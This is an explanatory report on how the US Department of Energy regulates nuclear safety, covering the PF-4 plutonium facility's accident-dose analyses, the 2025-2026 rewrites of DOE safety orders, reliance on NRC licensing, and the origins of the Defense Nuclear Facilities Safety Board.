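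The release fraction can matter even more. DOE's handbook gives a combined airborne and respirable fraction of 0.002 for a solution that boils and 0.00003 for one that gets hot without boiling. With the lower value, the same building has an unmitigated dose of about 1 rem and needs no safety-class controls. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has disputed this choice at Los Alamos, where the laboratory used the lower value for a fire after an earthquake because it assumed the solution would spill first. The Board thought the laboratory should assume the worse case, in which the solution stays in its container and boils.

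Small errors compound when eight factors are multiplied together, so the Department of Energy (DOE) requires the overall calculation to be conservative. DOE-STD-3009-2014 sets the leak path factor at 1 for the unmitigated case and the damage ratio at 1 unless the analyst can justify another value. It also makes the highest credible release fractions the default. For the weather, one permitted method uses conditions so unfavourable that the dose would be higher only 5 per cent of the time. Analysts can depart from many of these defaults with a good technical reason, and laboratories and their reviewers argue mostly about whether the reason is good enough.

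### The plutonium facility at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos plutonium facility, PF-4, stands on a system of geological faults. Its most troubling potential accident is an earthquake that starts a large fire. In December 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, approved a new safety analysis for the building. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected in *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2009) that the mitigated dose from such an earthquake and fire was more than 100 times the guideline, or more than 2,500 rem.

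NNSA had approved the analysis on the basis of improvements it had not yet made. It planned to strengthen the stands under the riskiest gloveboxes and expected this to prevent a large fire. The Board called this reasoning flawed because a furnace could topple inside a glovebox that stayed upright, and other ignition sources lay outside the strengthened gloveboxes. Until the improvements were in place, NNSA could count only the building's structure as protection in the analysis. The Board called for immediate steps to reduce the dose and for a better long-term strategy.

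The Department of Energy (2010) accepted the recommendation. The laboratory proposed tighter limits on the amount and form of plutonium in the building, which would cut the calculated dose by a factor of about 15. Workers had already removed nearly 11 tons of combustible material and replaced 195 filters with ones that could withstand 500°F. DOE also planned an automatic switch to shut off power to laboratory rooms in an earthquake. The reduced dose would still be several times the guideline, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu acknowledged that the building needed further upgrades.

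The laboratory and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board then disagreed about how to calculate the dose. NNSA approved a refined analysis in October 2011, but the Board's staff found that several of its inputs and methods were not cautious enough. The Board itself estimated a mitigated dose of more than 100 rem. According to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2017), the Board closed the recommendation on 3 January 2017 but noted that work remained to make the building suitable for long-term use.

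The structure itself is now much less of a worry. The Santa Fe New Mexican's *LANL's plutonium facility appears seismically sound, safety board says* reported that in 2023 the Board accepted an analysis finding that PF-4 could withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. The laboratory had spent about $100 million on seismic upgrades. Greg Mello, who runs the Los Alamos Study Group, which is critical of the laboratory, agreed that the structure was sturdy but argued that the ventilation, alarms and water supply did not meet the same standard.

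The main disagreement has been over ventilation. With active confinement, fans keep the air pressure inside a building lower than outside, so that air leaves only through filters. Passive confinement relies on walls and doors to slow any leak. In 2010 DOE committed to a ventilation system at PF-4 that would survive an earthquake and count as a safety-class control, and repeated the commitment in 2020. In March 2022 NNSA dropped that goal because the system would need upgrades far beyond those it had planned. NNSA would replace parts as they aged, but the safety analysis would rely on passive confinement.

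This makes the leak path factor much harder to calculate. The plutonium building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has two stages of filters, which the analysis assumes stop 99.9 and 99.8 per cent of the particles. Its leak path factor is 0.001 × 0.002, or two in a million. If the fans are off, the analyst uses a factor of 1. At PF-4, analysts have to model how smoke moves through the building after an earthquake, accounting for which doors are open, how long people take to leave and which way the wind blows.

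The assumptions greatly affect the answer. In *LANL PF-4 Updated Leak Path Factor Analysis*, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board noted that the leak path factor alone reduced the calculated dose from 218.6 rem to 24.2 rem. The result was less than 1 rem below the guideline.

In April 2024 Triad, the contractor that runs the laboratory, submitted a new draft analysis. It gave an unmitigated dose of 257 rem for the earthquake and fire and a mitigated dose of about 7 rem. It was the first analysis to count the sprinklers as a safety-class system, after the laboratory had upgraded and tested them. Sprinklers cool a fire, so less hot air pushes plutonium out of the room. The leak path factors for the first floor ranged from about 0.016 to 0.067.

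The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff reviewed the draft and concluded that the controls were adequate overall but that the laboratory had not fully justified its calculations. They knew of no other nuclear safety analysis that gave sprinklers a numerical credit for keeping radioactive material inside. Their main objections were:

- Each leak path factor came from a single arrangement of doors and walls, although interior walls could collapse in an earthquake.
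- The analysis assumed that sprinklers would rapidly shrink a fire, whereas analysts usually assume that they only stop it growing.
- The amount and position of furniture, paper and other fuel affected the result, but the limits on them were not among the facility's binding safety requirements.
- The laboratory fed the results of one computer model into another without calculating how the errors would build up.

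The laboratory replied that its analysts had found the sprinklers would still work with three times as much fuel in the worst cluster of furniture. It also pointed to pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, such as that the plutonium is already in the air when the fire starts and that some of it is outside the gloveboxes. These are reasonable points, but the staff said the laboratory should document its assumptions better before using some to offset others. They also wanted binding limits on combustibles, which would cost little and protect an assumption on which the public's safety partly depends.

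In February 2026 NNSA approved the safety analysis with conditions, most of them about fire protection, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). Triad then had 60 days to submit a plan for putting the analysis into effect. Triad wanted to introduce one part early, which lowers the seismic rating of most gloveboxes and sets a matching level of inspection, according to the Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026). Triad expects this change to make it easier to install new gloveboxes for making plutonium cores. The rating stays the same for gloveboxes that protect the public in the main accident scenarios.

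As of August 2025, uneven funding had delayed new earthquake-resistant fans and a backup generator. PF-4 also still shared a water supply with buildings that lacked earthquake protection, so after an earthquake workers would have to go outside and close valves by hand to keep the sprinklers running. Early in 2026, NNSA approved a new seismic hazard analysis for the site to replace the one from 2009, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for 22 May.

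PF-4 is safer than it was in 2009, with a stronger structure, better sprinklers and tighter limits on plutonium. But part of the fall in the estimated dose, from more than 2,500 rem to about 7 rem, comes from new modelling, so the fall does not measure how much safer the facility has become.

The guideline also leaves out how many people an accident would harm, because it considers only one person at the boundary. DOE had estimated that a release of about a kilogram of plutonium from PF-4 would cause nine cancer deaths on average. In July 2026 Sébastien Philippe of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his colleagues published an independent study with much higher figures. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) reported that in their worst case, in which more than a kilogram escapes, up to 3,200 people would develop cancer and about 1,000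 would die. Infobae's *EE. UU. subestima el peligro en caso de fuga de plutonio* (2026) reported Philippe as saying that an accident could be 10 to 100 times worse than the government had predicted. Both reports describe extreme and unlikely events. A mitigated dose of 7 rem does not settle the disagreement, because it holds only if the controls work as the analysis assumes.

### Readiness reviews before start-up

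A safety analysis describes a facility with trained staff, tested equipment and up-to-date procedures, and a readiness review checks that the actual facility has them. DOE Order 425.1D requires some form of review before a contractor starts or restarts a nuclear facility or activity.

The fullest version is the operational readiness review, which DOE uses for new high-hazard facilities, among others. The contractor's managers first make sure that the facility is ready. A contractor team independent of the work then examines the facility, followed by a DOE team. The reviewers question operators, watch them run the process and respond to mock emergencies, and check that each control in the safety analysis exists and works. They separate the problems the contractor must fix before start-up from those that can wait. Finally, a named official authorises the start-up.

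Smaller changes need only a readiness assessment, which can be as simple as a checklist. For one planned start-up at Livermore, the federal field office agreed that the contractor would use a checklist and that one of the contractor's own managers would authorise the start (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The contractor scheduled the assessment for August 2026 and the start-up for February 2027. It makes sense to match the review to the hazard, but if the contractor both does the check and authorises the start, the independent judgement comes earlier, when the federal office decides how demanding the review should be.

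A readiness review can also go out of date. At the Savannah River Site, a glovebox caught fire while workers were recovering a rare form of plutonium from old material. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* reported that they had used the process before with small amounts, but that day they had "orders of magnitude greater quantities". The extinguisher failed to put out the fire, which burned for 45 minutes, and its chemical irritated a worker's skin and eyes. Nobody found any contamination. An activity can need a new review even if its name and glovebox stay the same, so the rules need to specify how large an increase in quantity counts as a new activity.

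### How a safety case fails: Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct close to a fuel tank.

The fleet's safety case should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had drawn it up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The duct and the refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for years, so the analysts only had to notice that fuel could reach something hot enough to light it.

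*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crew's deaths. The people who worked on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, hired by the ministry as an independent adviser, examined the work properly.

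The Nimrod's safety case had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, roughly as good practice requires, but none of them treated it as an attempt to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written as far as possible by people who knew the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

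He also blamed the organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence, because years of cuts and restructuring had weakened its attention to airworthiness. He called for a regulator separate from the people who bought and flew the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority is separate from the operators but still part of the ministry, where it is now one of eight regulators and covers all aspects of air safety across defence. Under ministry policy, a unit needs the relevant regulator's explicit approval to be exempt from defence safety regulations.

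British nuclear operators have a related problem. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed panel that also proposed merging the civil and defence nuclear regulators, complained that safety cases are written for regulators rather than operators. The taskforce was mainly concerned about cost and delay, whereas Haddon-Cave was investigating 14 deaths. But a safety case that only a specialist reviewer can follow is little help to a shift manager deciding whether a broken fan matters.

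The safety analysis at PF-4 did lead to better emergency lighting. The Board's staff noticed that the calculated dose to the public depended partly on how quickly workers left the building, because open doors let plutonium out. The existing emergency lights might not have survived an earthquake, so the laboratory began installing ones that would. By August 2025 it had installed more than half of them.

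## Making the standard binding through departmental orders, regulations and contracts

A federal regulation requires Triad to work within PF-4's safety analysis. But most of DOE's detailed requirements, such as those for fire protection and earthquake design, are in internal orders, which bind Triad only through its contract. DOE can change its orders without the public process that a regulation normally requires, and it rewrote dozens of them in 2025 and 2026.

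### Policies, orders, standards and guides

The Department of Energy (DOE) calls its internal rules directives, and an order titled *Departmental Directives Program* (2024) governs how officials write them. A policy states broad expectations, and an order turns them into requirements. A technical standard, such as DOE-STD-3009, gives a detailed method and becomes mandatory when an order "invokes" it. A guide describes an acceptable but optional way of meeting a requirement.

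To change an order, the office responsible for the subject applies to the Directives Review Board, which has senior executives from six parts of DOE. Other offices comment on the draft, and the Deputy Secretary settles any disputes the offices cannot resolve. DOE's senior nuclear safety officials can object to directives in their field, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can comment on those that concern it. A representative of the laboratory directors may attend the review board's meetings as an adviser, but the public has no role in the process.

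An order binds DOE's own staff directly. To apply to contractors, it needs an attachment called a contractor requirements document, which sets out their duties and has to make sense on its own. DOE's contracts for running its laboratories and plants include a standard clause, DEAR 970.5204-2, that lets the government add this document to the contract without the contractor's consent. The contracting officer first gives the contractor time to assess how the new requirements would affect costs and schedules, and the two sides can tailor the requirements to the site. If a contract lacks the clause, the government generally needs the contractor's consent to add the document.

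If DOE cancels an order that is written into a contract, the contractor must still follow it until DOE amends the contract. This could slow down a hasty change, but amendments can be quick. DOE approved a new Facility Safety order on 5 August 2026, and it took effect 13 days later at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

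### Regulations

DOE also has three main safety regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 830 requires contractors to have a quality assurance programme. For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, they must also write a documented safety analysis, get DOE's approval for it and work within it. Part 835 limits workers' radiation doses and requires contractors to keep them as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Part 851 covers ordinary workplace hazards, largely by adopting OSHA's standards.

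| Instrument | Who can change it | Notice | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Internal review | DOE, over its own staff |
| Order | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Internal review | DOE, over its staff and through contracts |
| Technical standard | DOE | Internal review | DOE, if an order or contract makes it mandatory |
| Guide | DOE's Director of Management | Internal review | Nobody |
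| Contract | DOE alone if the standard clause applies, otherwise both sides | Time for the contractor to assess the effects | DOE, as the customer |
| Parts 830, 835 and 851 | DOE, by rulemaking | Published proposal and public comment | DOE, including by fines (for Parts 830 and 835, under the Price-Anderson Act) |

DOE enforces the standard whether it is imposed by order, regulation or contract. Putting a requirement in a regulation makes it public and harder to withdraw, but does not bring in an outside regulator.

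The regulations also rely on the directives for much of their detail. In an appendix to Part 830, which CustomsMobile reproduces, DOE explains that it judges the quality of a safety analysis when deciding whether to approve it. Its enforcement then concentrates on whether the contractor works within the approved analysis. A contractor with a weak but approved analysis may therefore be following the rule. DOE-STD-3009 and the approving official largely determine what counts as a good analysis, and DOE can revise that standard without a rulemaking.

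### Quick to write and quick to withdraw

Orders suit weapons work because DOE can write one for a single kind of facility, revise it soon after an accident, and adapt the review process if the contents are classified. Experts outside the department can still contribute. In its annual letter on DOE's standards, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) recorded that NNSA had accepted most of the suggestions from the Board's staff on two documents issued in early 2025, a standard on explosives and a directive on nuclear explosive safety. Public consultation on the directive would have been awkward because it governs work on warheads.

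But DOE can withdraw a directive just as easily. For nearly two decades, NNSA's chief of defence nuclear safety had carried out reviews every two years to support safety at the weapons sites. In August 2025, NNSA proposed cancelling the directive governing these reviews and its planned replacement, and it completed the cancellation that December.

DOE similarly dropped its requirement to use NQA-1, the nuclear industry's quality-assurance standard, when it revised its quality assurance order in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The revision also removed the order's requirements for safety software. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned the next month that safety controls could become less reliable and that DOE's field offices could have more to oversee. By March 2026 DOE had shown no interest in changing the order back. Fermilab's contract has since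 adopted a newer version of the order, 414.1F.

### The reactor orders

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which told DOE to approve at least three experimental reactors. The goal was for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The order also told DOE to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews, and in February 2026 the department announced an exclusion for advanced reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026).

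DOE created the Reactor Pilot Program and chose ten companies. It offered them no money, but they could build test reactors with DOE's authorisation instead of an NRC licence.

The licensing exemption in the 1954 Atomic Energy Act covers work "under contract with and for the account of" the government, which paid for its own nuclear plants at the time. The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the technical standard for approving the new reactors, uses the same phrase, but private companies are paying for these reactors. Under the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which builds on the pilot, applicants pay a project's costs over its whole life and can build on non-federal land, according to Gehin's *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the pilot's framework "legally dubious" in *Breaking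 News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026).

DOE also rewrote its orders for these reactors. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2025), which its Office of Nuclear Energy applies in place of the department's usual order, dates from August 2025. DOE gave the new orders to the companies but not to the public. They came to light on 28 January 2026, when Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported that NPR had obtained more than a dozen of them. NPR counted over 750 pages of cuts, about two-thirds of the original text. The changes included:

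- Seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages became one order of 23 pages, without the detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours.
- The old rules prohibited radioactive discharges into non-federal sewers, with a few exceptions. The new ones say only that operators should avoid them.
- Companies no longer have to put a named engineer in charge of each critical safety system.
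- They no longer have to use the "best available technology" to protect water from radioactive discharges.
- A worker can receive a higher radiation dose before DOE must open an accident investigation.

DOE told NPR that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and no sign that they were drafts.

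The changes in wording are better evidence about safety than the page count, because an inspector can enforce a prohibition but not a suggestion, and old rules can be long because they are repetitive. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thought ALARA was worth reconsidering, but she called the new environmental rules a clear loosening that the public should have had a chance to discuss.

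The cuts might not help the companies much. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, argued that without the detailed rules, it would be less clear to contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, pointed out that the old orders also included the steps for complying with other laws. A company that followed a looser order on discharges could break the Clean Water Act, which DOE cannot rewrite.

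DOE posted the orders online in February 2026 and answered NPR's freedom of information request by saying they were there, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). By then two companies had completed their preliminary safety analyses.

In January 2026 DOE proposed dropping some worker safety standards, including some for respirators and welding, to help the reactor programme move faster. Because these standards were in a regulation, Part 851, DOE had to publish the proposal, and outsiders could object before the change took effect. By contrast, outsiders first saw the reactor orders months after DOE had approved them.

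### The reactors that have started

Five reactors had reached criticality under DOE authorisation by August 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

| Reactor | Company | Site | Criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June |
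| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Company site in Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

Unity ran under the Launch Pad, and the other four were part of the pilot. DOE beat its target of three reactors by 4 July. Huff had considered that timetable extremely aggressive.

The Department of Energy did keep the main steps of its usual safety review. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reported that Valar got approval for its preliminary safety analysis in February and its final one on 23 April, and then faced an operational readiness review. However, the people supervising these reviews had a deadline to meet. Brumfiel found that each company had a "concierge team" that worked to speed up its application and reported directly to the Energy Secretary.

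The first four milestones were zero-power tests, in which a reactor produces almost no heat. These tests confirm the physics but put little strain on the cooling and shielding that protect people when a reactor runs at power, so they are weak evidence that the shorter orders are strict enough. Ward 250 had started to raise its power by late June, and that stage will be a better test.

### ALARA and Part 835

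ALARA was in both the orders and Part 835, so DOE could not drop it everywhere at once. NPR's documents suggest that officials began taking it out of the reactor orders as early as August 2025. On 9 January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a memo that approved ending ALARA and revising Part 835 and related directives. Ending ALARA was partly meant to reduce the burden on the nuclear industry.

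Campbell said that without ALARA, companies could use less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts, which would save money but could mean higher radiation doses. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that reducing doses had cost the industry money but did not think the cost had been a major problem.

A memo cannot amend a regulation, so contractors have to follow the existing Part 835, including its ALARA requirement, until a revised version takes effect. This may explain why a DOE spokesperson could deny in January that the department had removed the standard, even though the reactor orders no longer included it. In March the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was still asking DOE for drafts of any changes to safety standards that concerned the board.

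The Department of Energy (DOE) has since changed a requirement that also covers weapons facilities. Its order *Facility Safety* (2026), approved in August, requires new nuclear facilities to keep workers' exposure "within regulatory limits". That passage does not require designers to go lower. If DOE also removes ALARA from Part 835, the legal dose limit could become the main target for designers of a new plutonium plant.

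### Project Velocity and the weapons sites

The reactor orders applied only to facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy. Lyman warned in January that the changes might spread, and DOE was already working on a wider programme called Project Velocity. *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* (Wilden, 2026) reports that officials outlined the programme in a memo on 17 October 2025 and that it would rewrite dozens of rules to speed up work on warheads. The watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs argued in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that weaker oversight would endanger communities near weapons plants just as NNSA was expanding production.

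DOE also seems to have stopped using its normal review process for many of the changes. In a 2022 agreement, it promised to tell the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board about planned changes to safety rules and to include the Board in RevCom, the department's system for reviewing and commenting on drafts. In March 2026 the Board told Wright that it could not list the standards it would review that year, because DOE appeared to have changed how it managed and communicated revisions. The Board asked for a briefing, a written explanation and the drafts within 30 days.

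DOE had promised two of the stalled documents, a revised Facility Safety order and a new order on nuclear safety analyses, in response to the Board's advice. It had accepted many of the Board's comments on the drafts, but work on the new order then "slowed to a halt". In August 2025 the Board urged DOE to resume that work and received no reply.

On 13 August 2026 DOE released its first large set of new directives. By then it had renamed the project the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) put the number of revised or cancelled directives at about 58, including 34 in the lab's contract. Two members of Congress later counted 46 revisions and four cancellations.

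The new Facility Safety order explicitly covers NNSA, so changes have reached the rules for weapons sites. The order binds each contractor only once it is in that contractor's contract. Parts of the text seem to come from the reactor version, since both contain the same garbled phrase, "Configuration Management Facility safety requirements". The new order also cites an earthquake and natural hazards standard whose number includes "NE", the initials of the Office of Nuclear Energy.

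The order still requires several layers of protection, cautious design margins and backup for the most important active safety systems. Its design chapter covers new facilities and major modifications, so it does not by itself relax the design requirements for an existing building such as PF-4. But the order makes exceptions easier to get. The official who approves a facility's safety analysis must decide on an exemption request within 14 days, whereas the general rules of 2024 gave the office responsible for an order 15 working days just to advise on one. Contractors can now approve their own exemptions from industry codes. The "invoked standards" section, where an order makes technical standards mandatory, is blank. DOE-STD-3009 appears instead under "referenced standards", as a requirement for certain new facilities, but the official who approves the safety analysis can approve an alternative.

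Fermilab's contract does not reflect all the reactor cuts. It still includes the old radioactive waste manual, which the reactor orders dropped, and a 2025 version of the order on protecting the public from radiation. But Fermilab is a civilian laboratory, so its contract is only indirect evidence about the weapons sites.

DOE defended the package in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026). It said that Congress, GAO and the National Academies had complained for more than three decades about unnecessary complexity in its directives, and that it had worked with laboratory leaders and experts while keeping strong protections. The complaints are a good reason to simplify the rules, but they do not show that DOE removed the right ones. The laboratory leaders it consulted also run organisations that must follow the rules.

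In July GAO examined earlier changes to how DOE manages construction projects, which gave contractors more authority and limited independent reviews. GAO (2026) found that the changes could delay the discovery of problems and recommended that DOE and NNSA set goals and measures to judge whether their reforms were working.

In a letter of 20 November 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate the August package. They wanted to know whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new text, and what safety analysis DOE had done beforehand. They also objected that the changes eliminated standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. Without that reporting, the effects of the other changes could be harder to measure. They asked for a briefing on the planned review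 within 30 days.

### From DOE approval to an NRC licence

A company that wants to sell power from one of the new reactor designs still needs an NRC licence. The NRC plans to base part of its review on DOE's work, so departmental orders, which draw on civil regulation, could now also influence it.

Camacho's *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (2025) reports that the NRC and DOE signed an agreement in October 2025 under which the NRC defers to DOE's reactor testing and authorisation. NRC guidance signed that December lets its staff observe reviews at DOE and the Pentagon, ask questions and offer comments, according to Camacho's *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (2026). The NRC then proposed a rule that would let applicants use an earlier DOE or military authorisation as part of their case. In its advice to developers, *Proposed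 NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026), the law firm Orrick stresses that applicants would still have to show how the authorisation matches the NRC's requirements and fill any gaps.

There is a good case for reusing test data, since repeating an experiment may add nothing if DOE has already measured how a fuel behaves at high temperature. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told senators in May 2026 that the agency would compare such results with its own requirements and would not rubber-stamp anything. But he did not directly answer questions about how it would check the data's validity, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

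DOE's judgements are harder to reuse than its measurements, because a decision that a reactor has enough shielding depends on the rules in force when DOE approved it, while a fuel temperature is the same under either regulator. The NRC needs experienced staff to check those decisions independently. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said at the same hearing that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior, and hired 59.

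The NRC also lends reviewers to DOE. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Review of Recent DOE Updates to its Reactor Authorization Process* says that reviewers who disagree with a decision there must use DOE's procedure for technical disputes rather than the NRC's. They may be able to raise the same concern again when a company seeks an NRC licence for a later reactor, but that depends on the NRC's independence, which at least one DOE official seemed to discount. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reported that Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer helping to carry out Trump's nuclear orders, told a meeting to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

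The Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* reported that several of the pilot companies expected to begin filing licence-related applications in the second half of 2026. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that in July the NRC was still working out how much of DOE's information it could use. Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, "loved the idea" of both agencies using the same safety case, with additions for each design.

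## Choosing between self-regulation, an advisory board and an outside licensor

DOE could rewrite its safety orders in 2025 and 2026 because Congress had considered taking that power away from the department but left it in place. From 1987 to 2003, legislators and officials debated whether DOE should keep regulating itself, answer to an independent advisory board, or need licences from the NRC as a power company does. Congress chose an advisory board for the weapons sites. DOE later came close to requesting outside licensing but decided against it.

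### The 1987 review of the production reactors

Soon after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering what the accident implied for 11 of DOE's larger reactors. The National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, published in October 1987, covers four of them, one at Hanford in Washington State and three at Savannah River. These four made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive power. The committee that examined them had experience of commercial and naval reactors.

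The committee did not think the reactors were unstable in the way Chernobyl's had been, but they were old and some had suspected cracks. They relied on filters, rather than the containment building a civil plant would have, to hold back radioactive material in an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the committee could not rule out a severe accident, and that DOE and its contractors did not fully understand how the reactors would behave in one.

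The findings on management mattered more for the debate about regulation. The Library of Congress' *DNFSB*, a history of the board that came out of this debate, quotes the committee's phrase "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". DOE relied almost entirely on the contractors to notice safety problems and propose remedies, partly because they had more technical expertise. The companies, rather than the department, therefore did much of the regulating, and DOE often knew too little to disagree with them.

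Production also came before safety. Between 1979 and 1986, reactors at Savannah River ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle in an accident. DOE began reducing power only in late 1986, under pressure from the Academy's committee and the Senate.

The committee recommended that outside experts advise the Secretary, and Herrington set up a group under John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman. But DOE and its predecessors had a long history of ignoring advisers. In the late 1950s a reactor safety committee called containment domes "essential" for the Hanford reactor, but the government built it without them. A 1966 report that called for major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years.

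### Glenn's board and Nunn's

Senator John Glenn had been asking GAO to investigate the weapons plants since 1980. One of the worst polluters, the uranium plant at Fernald, was in his home state of Ohio. In April 1987 he introduced a bill to create a three-member safety board that could investigate and make recommendations, but could not set standards or shut a plant. Some House members wanted stronger oversight, and one House bill would have put the weapons complex under the NRC. Another would have created an administrator with the power to suspend operations.

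The NRC did not want the job. It said it was short of resources and had never dealt with weapons production, and it valued the separation between civil and military uses of atomic energy.

GAO supported Glenn's approach. Its *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987) listed what an overseer needed: independence, technical expertise, the ability to review facilities, a way to publish its findings, and the authority to make DOE "address" them. But a Secretary can address a finding by explaining why the department will not act on it, so the senators had to decide what should happen after a refusal.

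Glenn wanted the dispute to go to the President. Senator Sam Nunn's Armed Services Committee, which was responsible for the weapons programme, objected that this would draw the President into minor safety questions and make some of the board's advice binding in practice. DOE officials argued that publicity would be enough pressure, because the Secretary would have to answer each recommendation publicly and by a deadline. Glenn pointed out that much of what DOE and the board needed to discuss was classified, so the public might never hear about it.

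Nunn's committee also wanted to limit how much safety the board could ask for. It thought Glenn's wording treated a small leak the same as a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that opponents of nuclear weapons could sue the board to make it pursue every remote risk. The committee preferred the NRC's standard of "adequate protection", which does not require an operator to eliminate all risk. It wanted the board to consider the cost of its recommendations and to leave most environmental clean-up to the EPA and the states.

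The law Congress passed in September 1988 followed Nunn on most of these points. The President hears about a recommendation only if the danger is imminent or severe, or if the Secretary says DOE cannot afford to carry it out.

### What the Board can demand

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) began work in 1989 with five seats, which the President fills with the Senate's consent. It reviews DOE's safety standards, the operation of existing weapons facilities and the design of new ones before construction starts. The table compares the board's powers with those of a regulator and draws on the DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998), a report Congress requested.

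| Power | The Board | A licensing regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect facilities | Yes | Yes |
| Demand documents and testimony | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes |
| Set safety standards | No, but it can recommend changes to DOE's | Yes |
| Attach conditions to a facility's operation | No, but it can recommend them | Yes |
| Punish violations | No | Yes |
| Hold hearings | Yes, to gather information | Yes, including formal hearings where opponents can contest a licence |

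The Secretary can accept a recommendation or reject all or part of it. After a rejection, the Board can reaffirm or revise its advice, and Congress learns of the disagreement, but the Secretary makes the final decision.

The Board has no authority over naval reactors, the transport of warheads and nuclear materials, or waste facilities that the NRC licenses. It also cannot oversee a facility that does no defence work. A reactor or radiation laboratory at one of DOE's civilian science laboratories therefore had neither a licensor nor an independent board.

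### How well advice worked

By November 1998 the Board had issued 174 specific recommendations in 38 sets, and no Secretary had rejected any of them. Some directly addressed the weaknesses the Academy had found. After a 1993 recommendation, DOE created its first department-wide programme to ensure that staff in important safety posts had the right technical qualifications. After another, it compared its standards with the NRC's and brought the two closer together.

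A 1995 recommendation led DOE to sign "authorization agreements" with its contractors, which set out the safety conditions for hazardous work at a facility. The Board called them the contractual equivalent of licences. Forty were in place by late 1998, covering 77 facilities and activities, although the one for the plutonium facility at Los Alamos was still a draft. The comparison with licences is limited because both parties to an authorization agreement want the work to go ahead, whereas the NRC can refuse a licence to a company that wants one.

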